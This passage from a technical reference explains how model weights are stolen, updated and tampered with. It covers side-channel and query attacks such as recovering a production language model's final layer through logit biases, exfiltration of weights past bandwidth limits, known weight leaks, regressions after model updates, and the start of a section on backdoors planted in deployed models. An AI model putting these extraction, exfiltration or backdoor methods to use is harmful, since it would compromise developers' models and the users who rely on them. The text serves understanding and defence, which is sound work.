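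The other cause is that the data become less varied in deeper layers. A classifier has to give the same answer for many different pictures of a dog, so its layers gradually discard the differences between them. ReLU also turns many values into zeros. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never changes the sum, so it has no effect on power use.

An attacker can partly compensate by choosing suitable pictures. Photographs similar to those in the training data led to far fewer errors in the deeper layers than random pixels did. A convolution uses the same weights at many positions in a picture, so Qaiss and colleagues also chose, for each weight, the position where its input varied most. With 40,000 traces, this produced a working copy of VGG11, while using one fixed position did not.

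Networks with random weights are a poor guide to how well the attack works in practice. When the researchers chose weights at random between −5 and 5, the values became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer onwards. The values in the deeper layers then barely varied, and the attack failed completely there, although it got much further in the trained network.

### Why a working copy is cheaper

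The rounding that hides a weight's exact value also makes many errors in a copy harmless. If 0.123 and 0.124 lead to the same rounded sum for most inputs, a copy with the wrong one will usually give the same output as the original. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so it removes any error that leaves a negative number negative. A weight whose input is always zero can have any value without affecting the output.

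Qaiss and colleagues tested this by changing one weight in a convolution by the smallest possible step. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums matched the originals again. Small errors in early weights therefore have a limited effect on the recovery of later ones.

Sign errors are more serious. If all the inputs to a sum are positive, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of the sum but leaves its other bits unchanged. The predicted Hamming weight then changes by the same amount for every input, which doesn't affect the correlation. In the eight-layer network's final layer, such an error made the copy consistently get one class wrong. The researchers could detect the error with a few labelled pictures and reverse the signs again.

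The copies matched the originals in accuracy. This does not guarantee high fidelity, but there is some evidence that the copies were close to the originals. The researchers used copies of the eight-layer network to design pictures meant to fool the original, and these worked about as often as pictures designed with the exact weights.

Recovering only the early layers can also save an attacker work. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained new ones to replace the rest. The more layers they recovered, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

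They doubt that their techniques would work on large language models, which have many more layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, already had 96. Combining side channels with queries may be more promising for some networks. Qaiss and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements only to find which neurons are active, and calculates the weights from the network's outputs.

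## Recovering weights from hosted models

A hosted model's weights are files on the operator's servers, and users see only the model's outputs. An outsider can use those outputs to train an imitation or, in some cases, to calculate weights. Copying the files requires access to the servers or help from someone who has it.

A model trained to imitate another has different weights from the original. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that training can reach very different solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that the copy will agree with the original.

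Researchers have calculated some models' weights by treating them as unknowns in a set of equations. This has worked for the last layer of some commercial language models and for small networks that use ReLU.

### The final layer of a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It computes the scores by multiplying a matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, by a hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The vector's length, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

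Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of two. The table shows the scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| d | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees the scores but not W or the hidden vectors. The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. The scores for any further prompt would also be some combination of the scores for prompts 1 and 2. The four scores therefore vary in only two independent ways, out of a possible four, so the width must be two.

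The first two columns of scores also contain W in disguised form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix} = W\,G, \qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of G are the two hidden vectors, which the outsider doesn't know. More queries don't help, because a model with WG as its final matrix and its hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G would give exactly the same scores. Some relations between tokens are the same in both matrices. For example, the row for c is the sum of the rows for a and b in both W and WG.

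*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this to commercial models. Real scores contain rounding errors, so no set of scores is an exact combination of others. The paper therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how far a set of vectors extends in each independent direction. The measurements fall sharply once the number of directions exceeds the model's width. For five of six open models, the estimated width was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

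The commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word. Adding a large bias to four tokens lifted them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely, which revealed their scores relative to it. Repeating this four tokens at a time gave the full list of scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 25,000 requests for each prompt.

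OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. According to the paper's text, recovering the whole layer also worked for all five models, but its results table marks that step as not carried out for the last three, to protect the weights. The paper therefore demonstrates full recovery only for the final layers of ada and babbage. The recovered layers closely matched the real ones after the researchers allowed for the unknown G.

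The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million, or 2%, in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. It can't run as a language model alone, because the earlier layers produce the hidden vector it needs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, since these involve non-linear operations. They suggested that quantisation might help determine G, because if every weight in W is a multiple of some step size, few choices of G will produce such a matrix. Finding the right one is NP-hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

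Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. This reasoning is weakened by babbage-002, whose width of 1,536 is not a power of two. Their further guess, that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, depends on the first being right.

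OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues, making it harder or more expensive, so the published costs are out of date. Carlini and colleagues had calculated that the attack was about ten times cheaper when users could combine biases with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining methods being too slow. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that mapping the space of possible scores would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. Removing biases would have blocked every method they knew of, but customers use biases for legitimate purposes. Finlayson and colleagues also argued that providers should consider leaving the leak open, because it lets customers check which model a service runs.

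### Finding where a neuron switches on

An attacker can recover a whole network from its outputs if the network is small and uses ReLU. The graph of such a network's output is made of flat surfaces joined at creases. Each crease marks where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals the neuron's weights.

The six-weight network from the start of this reference has two neurons, A = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂), and its score is A − 2B. An outsider can hold x₂ near −0.6, raise x₁ gradually, and measure how much a small change in each input changes the score.

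| Value of x₁ | Change in score per unit of x₁ | Change in score per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −2 |

At 0.6 the slopes change by 2 and 2, so one neuron, A, has weights in the ratio 1 to 1. At 1.2 they change by −2 and −4, so another neuron, B, has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The sizes of the weights remain unknown, but they aren't necessary for an equivalent copy. The position of each crease gives its neuron's bias. At the second crease, 1.2 + 2 × (−0.6) = 0, so B has no bias.

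Recovering the signs of the weights takes extra work. For example, slope changes of −2 and −4 fit both a neuron with weights 1 and 2 that switches on as x₁ rises and one with weights −1 and −2 that switches off.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this approach to recover a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights. It took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. However, they had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a method that tests neurons using specially chosen inputs. On a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, finding the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

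That time covers only the signs. To recover a deeper layer's weights, an attacker first recovers the earlier layers and calculates their outputs. On average about half the neurons are off for any given input, so each crease reveals only some of a deeper neuron's weights. The attacker has to work out which creases come from the same neuron and combine several of them. According to Coqueret and colleagues, attacks failed beyond the third layer until a 2025 method recovered 95% of the weights in each layer of an eight-layer network.

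Some neurons almost never switch between off and on, so an attacker may need far more queries to find the inputs where they switch, or may never find them. A neuron that is always off has little effect on the outputs, so a copy without it still closely matches the original.

Hiding the scores makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. If a service returns only a label, an attacker can look for inputs where two labels tie. These inputs form a boundary that bends where a neuron switches on or off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovering networks with four and six hidden layers this way. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but the networks had only 16 neurons per layer and the test inputs were random noise, so the figure may not hold for real pictures.

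### Why the targets are still small

The attacks need precise outputs because they measure very small changes. When the toy network's inputs are 1 and −0.6, its score is 0.8. Raising x₁ by 0.001 changes the score to 0.802. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.80 both times, as if x₁ had no effect. The effect of a bigger step would still show after rounding, but the step might cross another neuron's crease, and large networks have many more creases.

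Qaiss and colleagues note that the fast attacks typically rely on networks that calculate with 64-bit numbers, while their image networks use 16 bits. In *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Abad, Carlet and colleagues tested extraction at 64, 32 and 16 bits and found that using all of a network's outputs together gives better estimates than using them one at a time.

Large language models pose further obstacles. A user can replace one token with another but can't change a token by 0.001, so they can't measure a slope directly. Carlini and colleagues add that these models contain attention and normalisation layers, which the attacks can't handle, and often use other functions in place of ReLU. The models are also orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.

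Until recently, attacks could not recover the weights of convolutional networks, partly because of max pooling. The crease where a neuron switches on disappears if another value in its patch is larger, because pooling then discards the neuron's output. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* that pooling also creates useful creases, where two values in a patch tie for the largest. At a tie, the same small grid of weights gives the same result on two different parts of the picture, which provides an equation for the weights. Enough ties determine the weights up to a common factor.

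The method used about 166 million queries to recover all the convolutional weights and 93% of the weights in the next layer of a modern version of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from 1998. At 100 queries per second, this would take 19 days. The method recovered every weight only in smaller networks, the largest of which was a cut-down LeNet-5 with three hidden layers.

Attacks on convolutional networks had also assumed that the outsider already knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that it can be worked out from the recovered weights. At each of a convolution's creases, the slope changes only for inputs inside the patch that the convolution covers there. The size of the patch gives the size of the convolution's grid of weights, and the spacing between patches gives the stride. The method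 identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

Coqueret and colleagues also went beyond fully connected networks. They used the electromagnetic method mentioned in the previous section to find the switching points of one layer at a time on a microcontroller, without seeing any scores. Their copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights agreed with the original on 93.2% of inputs. Their copy of a shortened MobileNet, which includes pooling and batch normalisation, agreed on 88.4%. Both copies match the originals much less closely than the near-exact copies that pure query attacks have produced of smaller networks. The method also requires a probe next to the chip, so it doesn't work on a model in someone else's data centre.

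### Copying the files from inside

Someone with access to the operator's servers can skip the mathematics and copy the weights exactly. The main technical obstacle is then the model's size. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send models of different sizes over a fast and a slow connection.

| Weights | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
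|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion at 1 byte | 8 GB | 64 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 1 trillion at half a byte | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion at 1 byte | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 trillion at 2 bytes | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

An operator can slow the theft of a language model's weights by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold them. Such a limit is feasible because the model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. If a token takes up about four bytes, a service that generates a million tokens per second sends out only 32 Mbit/s of text. With the limit set at that rate, a thief who used all of it would need 2.9 days to send 1 terabyte, but would crowd out the customers' answers and probably attract attention. Hiding the copy in 1% of the traffic would take 289 days, and the operator might well have replaced the model by then.

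The limit works less well for small models, and a thief can shrink a large one by quantising it first. It covers only the connections that the operator monitors, so it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. It also doesn't stop an administrator from copying the weights to a less protected machine inside the company, although confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a server's memory, can make this harder.

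Limits on outgoing data are therefore only one part of protecting weights. In May 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a report on the whole problem by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It covers frontier models, the most capable of their time, and argues that companies would have to start investing in security immediately if AI were to advance quickly. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Lahav's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. It estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defines five levels of security.

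Even strong security on a developer's servers doesn't protect copies that the developer has given to others. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA weights with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the weights spread. The source was presumably someone Meta had approved. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The Miqu files were a quantised, and therefore slightly degraded, copy of an older Mistral model. Both leaks let people run the model on their own computers, which no published query attack has made possible for a commercial language model of that size.

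## Updating or replacing a learned component

A developer who updates a product's model usually has both the old and the new weights, so they don't need to extract anything. The difficulty is making the new model work with the rest of the product, which the developer wrote and tuned around the old model. Even a compatible model that makes fewer mistakes can make the product worse.

### What the new model must match

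| Requirement | Usual result of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Tensor shapes | The model fails to load or run |
| Operators the runtime supports | The model fails to load, or part of it runs slowly on the main processor |
| Memory budget | The model fails to load, or the system closes the app |
| Input scaling and colour order | Wrong answers |
| Label order | Right answers under the wrong names |
| Tokeniser | The model processes the wrong text |
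| Quantisation scales | The app misreads the scores |
| Thresholds | The app draws the wrong conclusion from a correct score |
| Stored outputs | New results don't compare with old records |

The first three usually cause a visible failure. The others are more dangerous because the product keeps running. For example, an app's code might still contain the old model's output scale, 0.004, when the new model uses 0.008. The new model outputs a score of 0.8 as the integer 100, which the app converts to 0.4. If the cutoff is 0.5, the app labels a suspicious lesion harmless.

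A threshold can fail even when the app reads every score correctly. Suppose two models score the same five lesions.

| Lesion | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Malignant | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Malignant | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Benign | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Benign | 0.52 | 0.22 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the old model gets four of the five right. The new model would get all five right at a cutoff of 0.3, but if the developer leaves the cutoff at 0.5, the app misses every malignant lesion.

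Tokenisers sometimes stay compatible between versions of a language model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) notes that version 0.3 of one Mistral model only added 768 tokens after the existing ones, so every old token kept its number. Llama 3's tokeniser, however, is unrelated to Llama 2's, so a developer upgrading from Llama 2 has to replace the tokeniser along with the model.

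Some products also store a model's outputs. A search tool, for example, may keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each document and look for the vectors closest to the query's vector. Vectors from two independently trained models are generally not comparable, so a developer who replaces the model has to process every document again. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites 2020 research that avoids this by training the new model to produce vectors comparable with the old ones.

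### Ways to install a new model

The easiest way to update a learned component is to replace the model file that the app loads. The developer can keep the old file in case the new model causes problems. If the file is inside a signed package, the developer has to sign and distribute the whole package again.

A second procedure, refitting, loads new weights into an existing TensorRT engine. According to NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine*, the developer must enable refitting when building the engine, and the new weights must have the same count, data type and layout as the old ones. The application also has to stop using the engine until the refit is complete.

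A developer who changes some weights may also have to supply others. Constant folding probably explains some of these cases. In the earlier example, folding combined γ = 3 and five other numbers into a weight of 0.75 and a bias of −0.1. If retraining changes only γ, to 4, the folded weight becomes 1 and the bias becomes −0.2. Calculating these new values requires the other five numbers, which the engine no longer contains.

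An engine with replaceable weights can also be slower. For example, the formula for the GELU activation function contains fixed constants. If the developer marks every constant as replaceable, TensorRT can no longer fuse a convolution and the GELU after it into one routine. NVIDIA therefore lets developers mark only the weights they expect to change.

TensorRT can build weight-stripped engines, which leave out the weights to save space. By default, it optimises them on the assumption that the application will add the same weights that the builder used. A developer who wants to switch models by adding different weights has to choose another setting when building the engine.

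PyTorch has a library that builds TensorRT engines and refits them with new weights. PyTorch's *Refitting TensorRT Engines with Updated Weights* says that building an engine takes seconds to minutes, and recommends refitting when weights change often. The library's engines are not refittable by default. When it refits an engine, the library automatically recalculates folded batch normalisation. Developers can also turn on a check that compares the refitted engine's outputs with PyTorch's on sample inputs, which helps catch refits that fail without an error. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* adds that some operators can't be refitted because TensorRT stores their results as constants.

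If the graph has changed, the developer has to recompile the model. Recompiling allows a completely different design, as long as the compiler supports its operators, but the developer then has to test the new program on each kind of hardware it will run on.

Replacing the model on a microcontroller usually requires a firmware update, and there may not be enough space for one. Suppose a chip has 1 MB of flash, the model takes up 660 KB and the rest of the firmware 300 KB. This fits, but a safe update keeps the old firmware until the new one has started successfully, and two copies need 1.92 MB. The developer then has to shrink the model, add storage or accept that an interrupted update could disable the device. Devices that never go online keep the old model unless someone updates them by hand.

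With a chip like Taalas's HC1, the only way to replace the model itself is to replace the hardware.

### Adapters and their base model

An adapter is also a learned component, and it works only with the model that its developer trained it for. It stores changes to the base model's weights in a compact form. For a matrix W of 2,000 × 2,000 weights, a low-rank adapter might contain one matrix B of 2,000 × 16 numbers and another, A, of 16 × 2,000. The adapted model uses

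$$W' = W + BA$$

The adapter needs only 64,000 numbers to change 4 million weights, but the changes are valid only for the original W. If one weight is 0.50 and the adapter adds 0.10, the model uses 0.60. If an update changes the base weight to 0.70, the same adapter produces 0.80, a value nobody trained or tested.

Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its operating systems. *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that each version of the training toolkit contains the files for one version of the system model, which covers a range of operating-system versions. To support users on different model versions, a developer had to train an adapter for each. An adapter took up about 160 MB, so Apple told developers to keep them on a server and let each device download the one it needed. Training needed 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than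 5,000 for a complex one, and developers had to test every new adapter for quality and safety.

This arrangement has now ended. The last version of the toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In June 2026, a developer asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether a new toolkit was coming, and the reply was that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, suggested Apple's new Core AI framework for customisation. Developers who had built a feature on an adapter could keep their data and tests but needed a different way to provide the feature on new devices.

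### Negative flips

A more accurate model can still fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of test cases, y is the correct answer, and ŷ is a model's answer. The term after the sum is 1 for each case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong.

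A new model may get 93 of 100 cases right where the old one got 90, yet fail on four that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The negative flip rate is 4%. Sheng and Lu instead divide by the 90 cases the old model got right, which gives 4.4%. The accuracy figures alone do not determine either rate. A new model with 93 right answers could have from zero to seven negative flips. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 6.3 negative flips would be typical, because the new model would fail in 7% of the 90 cases.

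The value of the update depends on which cases changed. If the seven corrected cases are harmless moles and the four new failures are melanomas, the product has become more dangerous. Users may also have learned when to distrust the old model, but that experience does not prepare them for a new kind of error.

Yan and colleagues found that negative flips occur even when the design stays the same. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the pictures and correct errors on as many others. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 still introduced errors on 3%.

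Developers can train a new model in a way that reduces flips. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs, especially on examples the old model got right. Between two networks of the same design, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. But the new model was no more accurate than the old one in this test, so the results don't show how much of a real improvement the method would sacrifice. Giving more weight to examples the old model got right, without imitation, worked less well, and on a second image dataset it increased the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

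New classes are a common source of negative flips, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). If the developers of SkinLearn added an eighth lesion type, the network's boundaries between the existing seven would have to shift, and it could misclassify some pictures it used to classify correctly. An update can also make a model easier to attack without changing any of its answers on a test set. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new model still classifies correctly but that an attacker can now alter slightly to fool it.

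### Entanglement

Negative flips are failures of the model itself, but a better model can also cause failures elsewhere in the product. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For instance, changing one input to a model can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others.

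In one of their examples, three models vote on ten cases. Model A is wrong on cases 1 and 2, B on case 3, and C on case 4. No two models fail on the same case, so the majority is right on all ten. The developer then replaces A with a model that is wrong only on case 3. The new model is 90% accurate, compared with 80% for A, but it and B outvote C on case 3, so the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

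Corrections to a model's output cause similar trouble. If a model consistently underestimates body weight by 5 kg, another team may add 5 kg to its estimates. When the model's own team fixes the error, the product's estimates become 5 kg too high. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can end in a deadlock, where improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

The team that updates a model may not know who uses its outputs. Sculley and colleagues call these unknown users undeclared consumers. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) illustrates the risk with a model that receives a new tokeniser. Another system that relies on the model then starts to misjudge whether texts are positive or negative, and the mistakes reach business reports without any error message.

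Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen version of a model's outputs until the people who depend on them have tested the new version. Maintaining both versions costs money, and the frozen one gradually goes out of date.

### Regressions in language models

Customers of a hosted language model can't keep a frozen version for long, because the provider eventually retires it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measures how such a forced change affects the model's answers. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu gave three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test questions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

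| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

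Every update, including those that raised the score, made the answers to some questions reliably worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Xu and Wu found no reliable changes when they shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. The percentages are probably higher than they would be for a typical product. The researchers chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, and rejected several well-known ones on which the models answered most questions either always correctly or always incorrectly.

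The 3.9-point drop in instruction following came almost entirely from formatting. Under a looser scoring method that ignores some formatting differences, the drop was 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

Going back to the old model can be worse than the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old version's correct judgements, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the new version's. Updating Google's Gemini Flash from 2.5 to 3.5 lost 4.8% of correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A prompt tuned to the old model is therefore also worth testing before an exchange.

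Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an answer had become worse after a model update. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. No sign worked best for every task and every update. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often.

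One proof of concept sent the riskiest questions back to the old model. This approach requires the product to keep both models, which a phone may not have the memory for. Many of the signs used to identify risky questions also require access to a model's internals, which hosted services don't provide.

### Repairing a model whose original is lost

A company may need to change a model after losing its training files, for example because a supplier has closed. If the product contains a readable model file, the company can start from that. If it contains only compiled code, the company would have to decompile the model, repair it and recompile it.

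When Liu and colleagues recompiled models that BTD had decompiled, they found no noticeable difference in size or speed between the original and recompiled programs. DnD, the decompiler by Wu and colleagues, saves the recovered model in ONNX format, so a developer can open it in other tools.

Both groups mention patching and hardening (making a model more resistant to attack) as possible uses of a decompiler, but neither demonstrated them. Their experiments with recovered models concern attacks, recompilation and moving to other hardware. The proposal is reasonable, because a developer can retrain a model with ordinary methods once it is back in an ordinary format, but several difficulties remain.

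Correcting errors in the recovered weights may be difficult without the original weights, which Liu and colleagues had for ResNet18. Old compilers may also be a problem, because BTD gave identical results for compiler versions released over about two years, but a legacy product may be much older. Adding support for an unfamiliar operator takes an expert several hours if it is simple and several days if it is complex. Recompiling can also fail. When Liu and colleagues tried to recompile a recovered model with Microsoft's NNFusion, the compiler stopped with errors, apparently because of its own bugs, and they had to rebuild the network in PyTorch to check it.

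The repaired model may also introduce negative flips. Compiled programs don't contain the training data or settings such as the learning rate, so the company can't repeat the original training with one fault removed. But it can run the old program on as many inputs as it likes and use the outputs as a reference. Focal distillation needs only the old model's outputs and a set of labelled examples, so it might suit this case, though neither group tried it.

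### Approval for future changes

Regulators of medical devices face a tradeoff when manufacturers replace a model. Requiring approval for every retraining might lead a manufacturer to keep a worse model in use, but without limits on changes, the device in use could soon have little in common with the one that was approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and follows a version from December 2024. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan's three parts describe the planned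 modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects.

Brown and Szewczyk, two lawyers, write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer with such a plan does not need a new application for each change it covers. Changes outside the plan can still require one. For example, the maker of a skin-lesion app might plan to retrain its network every year on pictures from new phones, keeping the input format and lesion types the same. Adding a new disease would presumably need a separate application unless the plan covered it.

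The test method matters most for a learned component. If a plan requires only higher average accuracy, the update in the example above would pass even if all four negative flips were melanomas. A manufacturer could instead keep a fixed set of pictures that the old model classified correctly, limit how many the new model may get wrong, and allow no new failures among the most dangerous lesions. The manufacturer would also have to say whether the cutoff may change.

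### Deleting a model that has already shipped

Regulators sometimes require a company to remove a model altogether. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts. In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it collected from children without their parents' permission.

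These orders cover models because deleting the training data does not change the weights, so a company that kept the model would keep most of the benefit of the data it should not have used. Removing the influence of particular photos from existing weights is difficult, as is proving that it has been removed. Retraining without those photos is straightforward but can be expensive.

A company can delete a hosted model's files from its servers, including checkpoints and backups, and every customer loses access at once. Copies in products are harder to delete. An app update removes a model file only from phones that install the update, and old versions of the app may remain available elsewhere. Some companies can delete a model remotely, as Google can with Chrome's, but only once the device goes online. The weights in an offline sensor stay until someone replaces the firmware, and those in a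 chip like the HC1 last as long as the chip.

Some copies of a model belong to other people. Everalbum had also used its technology to develop face-recognition services for business customers. An order to one company does not automatically bind its customers, although it can require the company to contact them. For example, the FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to tell third parties to delete both the images from its face-recognition system and the algorithms developed with those images. Neither the company nor the FTC can recall copies that strangers have extracted, as the spread of the leaked LLaMA weights shows.

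Even within the company, a search for identical files can miss copies of a model, because folding, quantisation and compilation all change the stored bytes. A phone version may share no long sequence of numbers with the original checkpoint. Developers may also have fine-tuned the model or trained a smaller one on its answers. The company can find these derived models only if it recorded which model came from which.

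An order therefore has to say what counts as deletion. It can require the company to stop using and selling the model, destroy its own copies, send out an update that removes the model from connected devices, and notify customers who hold other copies. Removing the model immediately could harm people who depend on a product that can't work without it, such as a medical device, so the order may also have to allow time for a replacement. Recalling offline devices would come closest to complete deletion, but the cost might be hard to justify for a small model with little effect on anyone's privacy.

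## Altering a deployed model without its developer

Changing a single number can be enough to make a model give wrong answers, whereas copying a model requires all its weights, in the right order and with the right scaling. The six-weight toy network computes A − 2B and calls a lesion suspicious if the score is above zero. Reversing the sign of A's weight changes the score to −A − 2B. Because A and B are never negative, this score is never above zero, so the network calls every lesion harmless. In the usual 32-bit format, reversing the sign changes one bit. The attacker needs only write access and the position of that weight.

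Finding a weight that matters is harder in a network with millions of them. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that earlier methods relied heavily on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the output. Models on phones usually don't provide gradients, so researchers have looked for ways to alter models without them.

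Altering the model on one's own phone normally affects nobody else, so an attacker who wants to harm other people also has to get the altered model onto their devices or interfere with the model there. The distinction Huang and colleagues draw between one's own device and another user's therefore matters more here than for theft.

### A hidden branch in the graph

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) added backdoors to finished models without retraining them. A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain trigger, such as a sticker, appears in the input.

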